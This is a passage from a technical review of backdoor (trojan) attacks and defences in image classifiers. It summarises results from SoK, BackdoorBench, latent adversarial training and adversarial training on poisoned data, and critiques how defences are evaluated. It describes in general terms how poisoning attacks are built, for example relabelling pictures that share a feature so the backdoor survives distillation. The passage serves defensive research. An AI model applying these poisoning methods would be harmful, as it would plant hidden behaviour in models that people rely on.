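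Two of their other results are also consistent with the alternative triggers being ordinary adversarial examples. Alternative triggers often still worked after fine-tuning with the true trigger, which mostly passes the retraining test. After they fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels, new alternative triggers still worked more than 95% of the time for patches, blended patterns and warps. Ordinary adversarial examples would probably behave the same way, because adversarial training has to keep generating new attacks as the network changes. Each alternative trigger also fits only one picture, so it's less convenient for an attacker than a sticker.

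### Compressed training pictures

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) studies how reliably lossy compression acts as an accidental safeguard against trojans. Lossy compression, as in JPEG files, discards fine detail, which is often what faint triggers are made of. If someone compresses the poisoned pictures before training, the trojan may never form. The paper does not test defences that remove a trojan from a network.

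With standard compression of CIFAR-10 images, a faint frequency-based trigger called FTrojan had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 12.5% on a ResNet-18. An attacker who prepares the compressed files can preserve more of the detail that carries the trigger, without changing the software that opens them. This raised FTrojan's ASR to 94.9%. It also raised the ASR of WaNet, a warping trigger that survives standard compression better, from 77.6% to 98.4%.

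Part of the gain came from the compression pattern itself. In a follow-up test of FTrojan, ASR was 83.8% with both the trigger and the special compression, 42.1% with the compression alone, and 0.4% with neither. So the network had partly learned the compression pattern as a new trigger. The clean control in the retraining test resolves the same ambiguity between a surviving trojan and a newly learned one.

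Recompressing the images is an easy countermeasure to the restored FTrojan. At JPEG's default quality, it cut FTrojan's ASR on traffic signs to 17.9%. It doesn't work against every attack, because a second one that uses a coarse compression pattern as its trigger kept an ASR of 95.7%.

### Reuse with clean data

In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) is trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Many researchers treat distillation on clean images as a defence, because the student isn't trained on the teacher's responses to the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that this works for four common triggers. With each trigger, the attack success rate was at least 97.7% for a ResNet-50 teacher trained on ImageNet and less than 1% for its ResNet-18 student.

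They then planted a trojan designed to survive distillation. An algorithm looks for a feature that a few per cent of the training pictures already share, such as similar colours in one corner or a similar coarse pattern of light and dark. The attacker relabels those pictures as the target class without changing the pictures themselves. At test time, the attacker triggers the trojan by adding the feature to a picture. Some of the clean pictures used for distillation also have the feature, so the student learns the rule from the teacher's wrong answers on them.

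| Feature | Teacher: clean | Teacher: ASR | Student: clean | Student: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no trojan) | 76.7 | – | 70.5 | – |
| Corner of the picture | 73.1 | 100.0 | 68.5 | 96.2 |
| Coarse pattern | 74.6 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 96.7 |

The trojan lowers the teacher's clean accuracy by two to four points, and the attacker must control the teacher's training. Whether the trojan survives in the student also depends on the student's data. In a test with 50 ImageNet classes, the student's ASR was at least 94.7% when the target class was among them and zero when it wasn't. Lee and colleagues attribute the zero to missing examples of the hidden rule, but a student that has never seen a class is also unlikely to predict it.

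Other defences sometimes worked. In a ResNet-18, fine-tuning on clean pictures reduced the coarse-pattern trojan's attack success rate to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 54.7%. In a ResNet-50, the attack success rate was still 99.8% after the same fine-tuning. Distillation protects against triggers that are absent from the student's data, so testing it with only those triggers would make it look much safer than it is.

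### A protocol for testing removal

These experiments suggest a fuller test of a removal method than a single ASR after the defence.

1. Train one network with the trojan and one without it, and apply the defence to both. Keep an untreated clean network and one cleaned with the true trigger for comparison.
2. Measure clean accuracy, ASR and accuracy on triggered pictures for each.
3. Find out how many triggered pictures it takes to teach the untreated clean network the trojan, and use fewer than that.
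4. Retrain every network on the same pictures with the same settings, record ASR after each epoch, and repeat with different random starts.
5. Search for alternative triggers in the clean networks as well as the defended one, and count only the difference as evidence of a trojan.
6. Repeat the measurements after the kinds of reuse that users are likely to attempt, such as fine-tuning and distillation on clean data.

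The tests should include attacks, such as Refool, whose features overlap with those of ordinary pictures, because PAM looked nearly perfect until it was tested against attacks of this kind. The defence's settings should also stay fixed across attacks.

A company cleaning a downloaded network can't run most of this protocol, because it doesn't have the trigger or a clean copy of the network. It can only choose a removal method that has passed these tests on trojans planted by researchers, and hope that any trojan in its own network is similar.

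## Reviews and re-runs of trojan defences

Results for different trojan defences are hard to compare because researchers usually test their own methods on attacks, datasets and settings they choose themselves. In *SoK*, a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined how researchers had tested these defences and then re-ran a selection of them.

### Testing practices in 183 papers

The review covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading AI and security conferences. Abad and colleagues added the other two, Fine-Pruning and STRIP (which detects images containing triggers), because researchers often compare new defences with them.

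Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. In its conclusion, *SoK* gives 73% as the share tested *only* on the two small datasets, which is less plausible because most defences were tested on three datasets.

The test attacks are also old. The two most common are the patch and the blended trigger, both from 2017. The newest of the top five is SIG, which adds a faint signal to the whole image. Abad and colleagues date it to 2021, but BackdoorBench cites a 2019 paper for it.

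The table gives the approximate share of defences, in per cent, for which researchers reported each item.

| Reported | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 65 | 80 |
| Clean accuracy | 48 | 39 |
| An adaptive attacker | 55 | 67 |

Some of the missing clean accuracies are excusable because a detector that leaves the classifier unchanged is better judged by its detection and false alarm rates, but the omission is serious for a method that alters the network.

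Overall, about 58% of the defences were published with some consideration of an adaptive attacker, which contradicts the claim in the introduction to *SoK* that such tests almost never happen. The 58% figure is more credible because it comes from a paper-by-paper count, but it doesn't show how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences. Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

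### Re-running the defences

For the second part, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They planted trojans at poison rates from 0.5% to 20% with five attacks: a patch, a blended trigger, WaNet's warp, the clean-label attack Narcissus, and AdvDoor, which adds the same adversarial pattern to every picture. They also ran the defences on networks without a trojan. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

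*SoK* gives the number of defences as 16 in its abstract but 15 in its introduction. Its list of methods contains 16, of which 13 appear in the main comparison and three served only to detect trojaned networks.

The table shows results in per cent for seven defences at a poison rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and architectures. In PDB, the defender plants their own trojan during training to counter the attacker's. Trap and Replace confines the trojan to a part of the network that is easy to replace, BadExpert detects images with triggers, and Metasift searches the training data for a clean subset.

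| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 64.8 | 36.7 | – | – |
| Neural attention distillation | 64.5 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2 | 18.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| I-BAU | 40.2 | 24.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 57.9 | 63.5 | 16.0 | 84.6 |
| BadExpert | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 57.3 |
| Metasift | 12.3 | 22.7 | 70.8 | 0.2 |

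Abad and colleagues rate PDB and attention distillation best overall on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, both generally kept clean accuracy at 92–99% and ASR at about 10–18%. On CIFAR-100, however, ASR was about a third, which is too high to be safe. PDB didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within the ten-hour limit.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked. Its average attack success rate was at most 1% on every architecture, and its clean accuracy was about 66–80%, roughly the same as without a defence. The other defences left the trojan active, ruined the classifier, or both. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift's clean accuracy was only about 12%, even when the training data contained no trojan. Since CIFAR-100 is the easier dataset, Metasift's settings probably just happen to suit ImageNet-1K.

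On ImageNet-1K, attention distillation probably produced networks that each gave the same answer to every picture. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if its answer is the target class and 0% if it isn't, so the 50% ASR doesn't mean that half of a trojan survived. Clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes, and ASR was also 50% for networks that had never had a trojan.

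### Default settings

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its public code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. The argument for using default settings is that a real defender can't use the attack success rate to tune a defence.

A defender can measure clean accuracy, however, and would change the settings and try again if an ImageNet classifier were right only 0.1% of the time. A fairer rule would let researchers tune every method on clean accuracy alone, with the same number of tries for each. This might fix some of the classifiers that lost their accuracy, but it wouldn't help with those that stayed accurate and kept the trojan, because the defender would see no sign of a problem.

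The re-runs are therefore good evidence that published settings don't carry over to a larger dataset, which matters to anyone who downloads the code. They are weaker evidence that the methods can't work on a larger dataset.

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues also tested how much settings matter by varying one setting of each defence on CIFAR-10. Giving distillation more weight in neural attention distillation severely reduced clean accuracy, while giving it less left the blended trigger working. I-BAU was much less sensitive, but it is one of the methods that ruined the ImageNet-1K classifiers, so stability on one dataset doesn't guarantee stability on another.

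Abad and colleagues propose scoring a defence's consistency across datasets by the average distance of its ASRs from their mean. For example, ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets have a mean of 30%, so the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points and the score is 20. Lower scores are better. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored best, but the first two badly damaged the ImageNet-1K classifiers and PDB produced no result on that dataset. A defence that destroys the network can score well on this measure, as it can on ASR.

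### What the averages conceal

Like average accuracy, an average ASR can hide an attack that still works. On CIFAR-100, PDB and attention distillation cut ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers such as patches, but their averages in the table are above 30%, so ASR for some other triggers must be much higher than that. The worst result for each defence would be more informative than the average.

Attacks that fail without any defence also skew comparisons of defences. AdvDoor and Narcissus had an ASR below 2% on undefended ImageNet-1K networks and below 6% on MNIST. Abad and colleagues leave out results for these attacks, so the ImageNet-1K comparison covers patches, blended triggers and warps. Narcissus was at a particular disadvantage because a clean-label attacker can alter only pictures of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K.

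Even attacks that worked often had attack success rates (ASR) well below 100%. The average ASR on undefended CIFAR-100 networks was about 74%, weighting every attack and architecture equally. Spectral signatures, at 63.5%, therefore reduced it by only about ten points.

Abad and colleagues repeated one patch experiment ten times, on a ResNet-18 with a poison rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. Small differences between defences in a single run are therefore weak evidence of which is better.

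### BackdoorBench and a larger comparison

BackdoorBench, which began in 2022, applies one protocol to every method, using the same code to prepare the data, plant the trojan, apply the defence and calculate the scores. Wu and colleagues also publish the poisoned data and trojaned networks so that others can test new defences on the same networks.

The first version covered 8 attacks and 9 defences, with 8,000 pairs of attack and defence across five architectures, four datasets and five poison rates. The extended version, which Wu and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, provides code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and results for 12 attacks and 16 defences on four architectures. These results cover 11,492 pairs, about three quarters of the 15,360 in a complete set.

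On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, most defences weakened the trojans in a ResNet-18 with a poison rate of 5% without a large loss of clean accuracy. Most did much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Overall, these results look much more encouraging than those in *SoK*, but the results of both projects suggest that success on small datasets is a poor guide to success on larger ones. ImageNet-1K is an even harder test, with five times as many classes as Tiny ImageNet.

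Most defences in BackdoorBench removed the patch trigger easily, but the blended trigger resisted many of them on all four datasets. Researchers who test only on patches are therefore using one of the easiest attacks. Both triggers date from 2017, so an old attack can still be a demanding test.

A higher poison rate sometimes made a trojan easier to remove. With filters such as spectral signatures, ASR after the defence mostly rose with the poison rate, probably because the filter missed more poisoned pictures. With fine-tuning, ASR typically rose at first and then fell sharply as the poison rate increased. Wu and colleagues explain the fall using a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 5%, the trojaned network already got 99% of the clean fine-tuning pictures right, so fine-tuning changed it little. Fine-tuning changed the network more at a poison rate of 10%, where it initially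 got 92% right.

That example is unusual, though. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the data alters every training picture of the target class. The network never trains on an unaltered one, which could account for many of its errors on clean pictures.

Wu and colleagues also introduce the robust improvement rate, a score that is harder to raise by ruining the classifier. It works like the defence effectiveness rate but uses the rise in accuracy on triggered pictures instead of the fall in ASR. If a defence reduces a ten-class network from 90% clean accuracy to random guessing, and accuracy on triggered pictures rises from 0% to 10%, it scores 0.15 on the new measure and 0.55 on the older one. Doing nothing scores 0.50 on both.

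*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) is a still larger comparison of trojan removal, with 16 methods, eight attacks and 122,236 experiments. It considers only defenders who have the trained network and a small set of clean pictures, which makes the methods easier to compare than the mixture in *SoK*. Most newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones in overall performance or consistency. Any gains that newer papers reported on their own chosen tests mostly disappeared under common conditions.

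### How stealthy the test attacks are

Researchers often call an attack stealthy because people can't see its trigger, but a defence may look for other traces. For ten attacks, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured how much the trigger changes the picture and how far triggered pictures separate from clean ones in the features. They also looked in the parameters for channels that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have an unusually large influence on later layers.

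The table gives average results for six of the attacks on ResNet-18. Each number is a percentile among the attacks tested on the same dataset, so 0 means the smallest trace and 1 the largest.

| Attack | Trigger | Picture | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Slightly coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | Warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
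| Adap-Patch | Patches, planted so that features overlap | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, clean labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised pattern, clean labels, no overly sensitive channels | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No attack had the smallest trace in all three places. Abad and colleagues had cited Grond as an attack that is stealthy everywhere, but it ranks near the middle for how much it changes the image. The two papers share three authors, so this is partly a correction by the same group.

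Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate, measures of the picture agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. Their average correlation was −0.11 with measures of the features and −0.24 with measures of the parameters. How faint a trigger is in the picture is therefore almost no help in predicting how easy the trojan is to find inside the network. The stronger idea in the paper's title, that triggers which are harder to detect in the picture tend to be easier to detect in the parameters, is less certain. When Tajalli and colleagues accounted for results for the same attack not being independent, the plausible range for the −0.24 ran from −0.41 to 0.07.

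A failed attack can also look stealthy. At a poison rate of 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet, Adap-Patch had an ASR of only 0.26%, so the network had barely learned a trojan that could leave traces. Removing every combination with an ASR below 80% didn't change which attack had the smallest trace in each place, but it left Adap-Patch and Grond with one combination each. Tajalli and colleagues therefore retrained both combinations 14 more times. In every run, Adap-Patch's traces were smaller than those in any of 28 comparison networks on two of the three feature measures, and Grond's were smaller on two of the three parameter measures.

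They also compared the traces with the results of ten defences. Defences that reconstruct a trigger depended most on traces in the picture, detectors that examine features depended most on traces in the features, and pruning and repair methods depended most on traces in the parameters. A defence that examines features should therefore be tested against an attack like Adap-Patch. Testing it only on faint triggers such as WaNet's could make it look much stronger than it is.

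### Reporting standards

In tests of trojan removal, researchers should report every figure before and after the defence and separately for each attack, so that readers can find the worst case and spot attacks that never worked. Abbasi and colleagues ask for true and false positive rates for detectors, and for the added computation and delay for both kinds of defence.

Abad and colleagues also ask researchers to run the defence on a network without a trojan, report averages and standard deviations over several runs, put equal effort into tuning every method, and test against an adaptive attacker. Most users' networks will have no trojan, and the Metasift result on CIFAR-100 shows how much a defence can damage such a network. Attacks need repeated runs too. In five runs that differed only in their random start, Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 63.6% to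 99.8%, so a defence tested on the weakest run would look more effective than it is.

The guidelines in *SoK* don't include a retraining test. A defence could meet all of them and still only suppress the trojan.

Few research groups can run 170 days of computing for each new defence. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to include, and BackdoorBench's leaderboard and downloadable networks already provide much of that for small datasets. A shared set of trojaned ImageNet-1K networks is needed most, because most of the re-run defences failed on that dataset and testing on it takes the most computing.

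## Experiments that test unseen attacks and trojans together

A company that trains a classifier on pictures from the web and lets strangers submit pictures to it faces both trojans and test-time attacks. Most researchers test a network against only one of these, so they can't notice when a defence against one makes the network more vulnerable to the other.

Casper and colleagues tested unseen attacks and implanted trojans on the same network in their 2024 study of latent adversarial training (LAT). They wanted to protect a network from failures its developers haven't found, without using examples that trigger them.

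### Changing a hidden layer instead of the picture

Suppose we cut a network in two at a hidden layer. The front part, $f$, turns a picture into that layer's output, and the back part, $g$, turns this output into class scores. Adversarial training (left) and LAT (right) differ only in where the attacker adds the change $\delta_i$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\big)\qquad\qquad\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

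Both cases use PGD for the search, and training updates both parts of the network. Casper and colleagues use the change to the hidden layer to represent the effect of an image nobody has anticipated. They don't expect a real attacker to alter that layer directly.

A toy network with three features in its hidden layer shows how this could weaken a trojan with an unknown trigger. The "dog" score is the first feature, and the "bird" score is the second plus four times the third. The third feature is 0 on every clean picture and 1 when the attacker's patch is present. A dog picture with features (3, 1, 0) scores 3 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", but the patch raises the "bird" score to 5.

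A defender who searches over pixels would have to find something like the patch, which a small L_p change may never produce. Searching in the hidden layer is easy. The direction (−1, 1, 4) raises "bird" over "dog" fastest, so the search mostly raises the third feature, and a change of length 0.47 produces a tie. Without the trojan, a tie would take a change of length 1.41. The defender then trains the classifier to label the altered features "dog", which reduces the weight of 4 that the trojan depends on.

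Casper and colleagues limit the altered values to the range of values across all neurons in the batch before the change. The value of a neuron that is inactive on clean pictures can therefore still rise, like that of the third feature in the example.

The search can also reach hidden states that no picture produces. This may help it cover failures that a search over pictures would miss, but training may also target failures that can't happen.

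A later defence provides better evidence that a search in a hidden layer can find a trojan. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the shortest single change $s$ to the last hidden layer that sends every clean picture to class $k$:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\|s\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)\cdot(h_i+s)\ge0\ \text{ for every picture } i \text{ and class } j\neq k.$$

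Here $h_i$ holds the features of picture $i$, and $w_j$ holds the final layer's weights for class $j$. In a trojaned ResNet-18, the change calculated for the target class from clean pictures alone closely matched the real trigger's effect, neuron by neuron. Iwahana and colleagues identify the target class by its unusually short change, then fine-tune the network to answer correctly despite that change. They report better trojan removal than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. Their results support the idea behind LAT but don't test LAT itself, because their method uses one change for all pictures, while LAT searches for a separate change for each picture.

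### Earlier work on hidden layers

Researchers first used hidden-layer training to improve ordinary L_p robustness. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks. They set the size of the perturbation to each layer based on how much ordinary adversarial images change that layer's activations. The networks were less accurate under these attacks than under attacks on the input image.

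They then fine-tuned the networks for one to five epochs on attacks against both the image and one hidden layer. For comparison, they gave one network further ordinary adversarial training and trained another with random noise in the hidden layer instead of an attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The ImageNet results use a subset of the classes, combined into nine groups.

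| Pictures | Fine-tuning | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 87.27 | 46.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hidden noise | 87.31 | 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | LAT | 87.80 | 53.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 60.38 | 22.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hidden noise | 60.27 | 21.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | LAT | 60.94 | 26.41 |
| ImageNet, nine groups | Adversarial training | 91.83 | 16.04 |
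| ImageNet, nine groups | Hidden noise | 91.59 | 17.32 |
| ImageNet, nine groups | LAT | 89.86 | 20.11 |

The noise made little difference, so the gain comes from searching for damaging changes. However, the LAT figures are for the layer that worked best on each dataset, and that layer varied a lot. Kumari and colleagues also measured these scores with PGD, so a stronger attack such as AutoAttack might reduce the gain.

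*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, also lists a single-step version of LAT that takes less computation. Early work on LAT focused on L_p attacks. Casper and colleagues were the first, as far as they know, to use it against trojans and non-L_p attacks.

### Eight trojans and eighteen attacks on one ResNet-50

The image experiment by Casper and colleagues went as follows.

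1. Fine-tune an ImageNet ResNet-50 on poisoned data to plant eight trojans. Four have a patch of 64 × 64 pixels as the trigger, and four have a natural feature that some photographs already contain. The trojans lead to randomly chosen wrong classes.
2. Fine-tune the network for one epoch on clean ImageNet pictures with adversarial training, LAT or random noise in the hidden layer.
3. Save the network at several points during this epoch, and repeat the training with different limits on the size of the change.
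4. Measure each saved network's accuracy on clean test pictures, on pictures altered by 18 held-out attacks, and on pictures with the eight triggers.

The random noise has the same norm as the LAT changes, so comparing the two again separates the effect of the search from the effect of disturbing the layer.

For each kind of robustness, Casper and colleagues plotted the change in clean accuracy against the change in robust accuracy and drew the Pareto frontier. Every network on the frontiers was trained with LAT. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than adversarial training did for held-out attacks, 68% more for patch trojans and 1.5% more for natural-feature trojans.

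The gain for natural features is small, perhaps because every method already trained on direct counterexamples to these trojans. The clean training pictures presumably include correctly labeled photographs that contain those features, which leaves less for LAT to add. They include no such counterexamples for patch trojans, because no clean photograph contains the attacker's patch.

### What the area measures

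The area under the frontier covers every combination of clean and robust accuracy that at least one tested network matches or beats. A 68% greater improvement in area doesn't mean 68 points more accuracy, and the percentage depends on the point from which the area is measured.

Suppose adversarial training produces one network that loses 1 point of clean accuracy and gains 2 points of robust accuracy, and another that loses 3 and gains 4. LAT produces one that loses 1 and gains 4, and another that loses 3 and gains 5. If we measure the area from a clean loss of 5 points and a robust change of zero, adversarial training gets $2\times4+2\times2=12$ and LAT gets $2\times5+2\times4=18$, which is 50% more. If we keep the clean loss at 5 points but start from a robust loss of 10, the areas for the same networks are 52 and 58, and LAT's lead falls to 12%.

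Casper and colleagues don't say where their areas start, so the percentages are hard to compare with results from other papers. The stronger result is that LAT models make up every frontier, since this doesn't depend on where the areas start.

The area also combines all 18 attacks, so it doesn't measure union accuracy. Similarly, the trojan results don't show whether any single trigger still works well.

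### How far the result reaches

Casper and colleagues chose the layer for LAT by trying different layers and looking for high clean and robust performance. If they measured robustness with the held-out attacks or the planted triggers, these were no longer fully unseen. LAT may also have had more tuning than adversarial training that perturbs the images directly, which doesn't require choosing a layer. Casper and colleagues publish the comparison of layers only for a text classifier, where the third of 24 layers worked best.

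The ResNet-50 experiment applied LAT to the output of the last residual block, which is followed only by an averaging step and one linear layer. LAT at this point can train the earlier layers to keep the classes further apart, but it can't reveal faults that arise between this layer and the final classifier, because so little lies between them. The toy network above has the same structure, so the explanation of how LAT weakens a trojan still applies. The experiment provides little evidence about LAT in earlier layers of an image classifier.

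The defender in this experiment also has the whole clean ImageNet training set, over a million labelled pictures, which is far more than most people who download a model have. With that much data, a defender could avoid the trojan altogether by training a new network, though this would take much more computation.

A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers about 8% of a standard ImageNet picture, so it may hide part of the subject. Some of the gain in accuracy on these pictures could come from LAT making the network better at recognizing partly hidden subjects, not from weakening the trojan. Running LAT on a ResNet-50 without trojans and testing it with the same patches, as a control, would have separated the two effects.

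The study doesn't test whether the trojans return after retraining on a few poisoned pictures. Trojans did return in this way after several other fine-tuning defences that had brought ASR close to zero. The LAT results therefore show that the triggers did less damage after fine-tuning, but not that the trojans were gone.

All the image results are for a ResNet-50. The study also covers language tasks, where LAT was less consistent. On a text classifier, it improved the area by only 1.1% for robustness and 1.0% for trojan removal. On a text generator, adversarial training removed trojans better than LAT on one of two datasets, and every method made the trojans stronger at some settings. Casper and colleagues describe LAT as less predictable than adversarial training and harder to configure.

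### When L_p training makes things worse

Most of the networks saved during adversarial training were less accurate under the 18 held-out attacks than the network was before that training. Some training runs and saved networks did improve, so Casper and colleagues say their results only appear to contradict the ImageNet-UA results, in which L_p training raised a ResNet-50's UA2.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain why the usual result was different. A single epoch of fine-tuning may be too short for robustness to develop but long enough to lower clean accuracy. Weak test attacks could also explain the result. When Kang and colleagues chose their attack settings at random, an ordinary ResNet-50 beat an L2-trained one. Casper and colleagues don't report the attack sizes they used in the LAT experiment.

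The 68% is weaker evidence for LAT if adversarial training, the baseline, usually lowered robustness to the held-out attacks. Comparing LAT with perceptual adversarial training or variation regularization, both designed for unseen attacks, would be more informative.

### Later work on LAT

Researchers have since used LAT mainly on language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT affects a model's refusals of harmful requests, and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses it to make a model keep desirable traits. Both follow the same basic idea as the image experiment, but their results don't cover patches or fog.

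*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) covers classification, but it aims to improve generalization rather than resistance to an attacker. Its method learns which changes to make in any hidden layer, and these changes can raise or lower the loss. None of these papers repeats the ImageNet experiment, so the results for unseen attacks and trojans still come from a single study.

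### Adversarial training on poisoned pictures

Casper and colleagues applied adversarial training to networks that already contained trojans, and they used clean images. If a developer instead trains adversarially from the start on data they don't know is poisoned, the network keeps seeing the trigger during training.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make an image classifier much easier to trojan. They added a small sticker to pictures of the target class, left the labels correct, and trained networks on the poisoned data with and without PGD attacks.

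| Pictures | Training | Clean | Robust (PGD) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0.0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising layers only | 90.8 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

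The stated poison rate is 5% of the training examples. For the full ImageNet, this can hardly mean 5% of all images, since a single class makes up only about 0.1% of them.

Weng and colleagues think the cause is the kind of features the network learns. An ordinary network can recognise a bird from faint patterns that predict the label well but change easily under attack. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable, so the network has to depend on features that survive small changes. Small changes barely affect a solid sticker, which always appears with the label "bird" in the poisoned data.

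This also helps explain why Manoj and Blum got the opposite result on MNIST, where adversarial training stopped the trojan almost completely. Their attacker used wrong labels and a trigger within the training limit, so the poisoned labels contradicted adversarial training's requirement that an image keep its correct label under any change within that limit. A correctly labelled bird with a sticker causes no such contradiction, and a sticker that changes pixels by more than the limit is also outside the changes used in training.

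The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) questioned the term "trade-off" and suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks rely on different features and so learn triggers more readily when the labels match the images. The results fit this claim better than a general trade-off. On CIFAR-10, adding denoising layers without adversarial training raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero, so the increase doesn't require robustness. On MNIST, combining these layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% robust accuracy and an ASR of 20.8%, close to that of the ordinary network.

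The feature-based explanation is also incomplete. Weng and colleagues tried a trigger that sets the blue values in a small area to zero, which they consider a fragile feature. Adversarial training still raised the trigger's attack success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

They argue that adversarial training also helps with trojan removal, because it makes triggers easier to reconstruct. With a complex watermark on ImageNet, Neural Cleanse reduced ASR to 39.8% in an ordinary network and to 4.0% in an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network was trained on mislabelled images and the adversarially trained one on correctly labelled images, and their ASRs before Neural Cleanse were 96.3% and 49.7%. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from adversarial training. The same problem affects their finding that spectral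 signatures work worse on adversarially trained networks.

### Matching the training attack to the trigger

Weng and colleagues mainly tested L∞ training against patches. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the training attack and the trigger. They found that adversarial training often does protect against trojans if the attack and trigger match.

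For a patch with correct labels on CIFAR-10, raising the perturbation limit in L∞ training increased ASR, which was still 100% at 12/255. At 16/255, ASR dropped almost to zero, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training on spatial attacks, which move pixels instead of changing their values, gave a similarly low ASR with about 85% clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels distorts the patch, so the network can't rely on its exact shape.

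Training against spatial attacks didn't stop blended triggers, which cover the whole image, but training against L∞ attacks with a small limit did. For each trigger, the table compares the better training attack with random changes that lower clean accuracy by about the same amount.

| Trigger | Training | Clean (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68 | 44.98 |
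| Patch | Spatial attacks | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |
| Blended | L∞ attacks, 4/255 | 87.17 | 4.56 |

So the search for a damaging change matters here too. The result also suggests that spatial training might have been a stronger baseline in the LAT experiment, which compared LAT with L_p training for removing patch trojans, although fine-tuning on clean pictures isn't the same as training on poisoned ones.

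A defender doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial attacks with L∞ attacks of up to 2/255. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, with a maximum of 5.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, average ASR was 5.5%, but one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. Neural attention distillation left an average ASR of 7.8% on CIFAR-10 with 88.2% clean accuracy, but it needs clean data.

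The loss of clean accuracy is too large for many uses if trojans are the only concern. It is easier to accept if the developer wants adversarial training anyway. But these experiments report only clean accuracy and ASR, so they don't show how well the combined training protects against test-time attacks.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack with their defence in mind, and it reached an ASR of at most 2.8% against L∞ training. This is weak evidence of security because the attack was not strong even against ordinary training, where it reached only 1.7%, 25.1% and 48.7% at the three sizes they tried. They tested it against L∞ training alone, not the combination.

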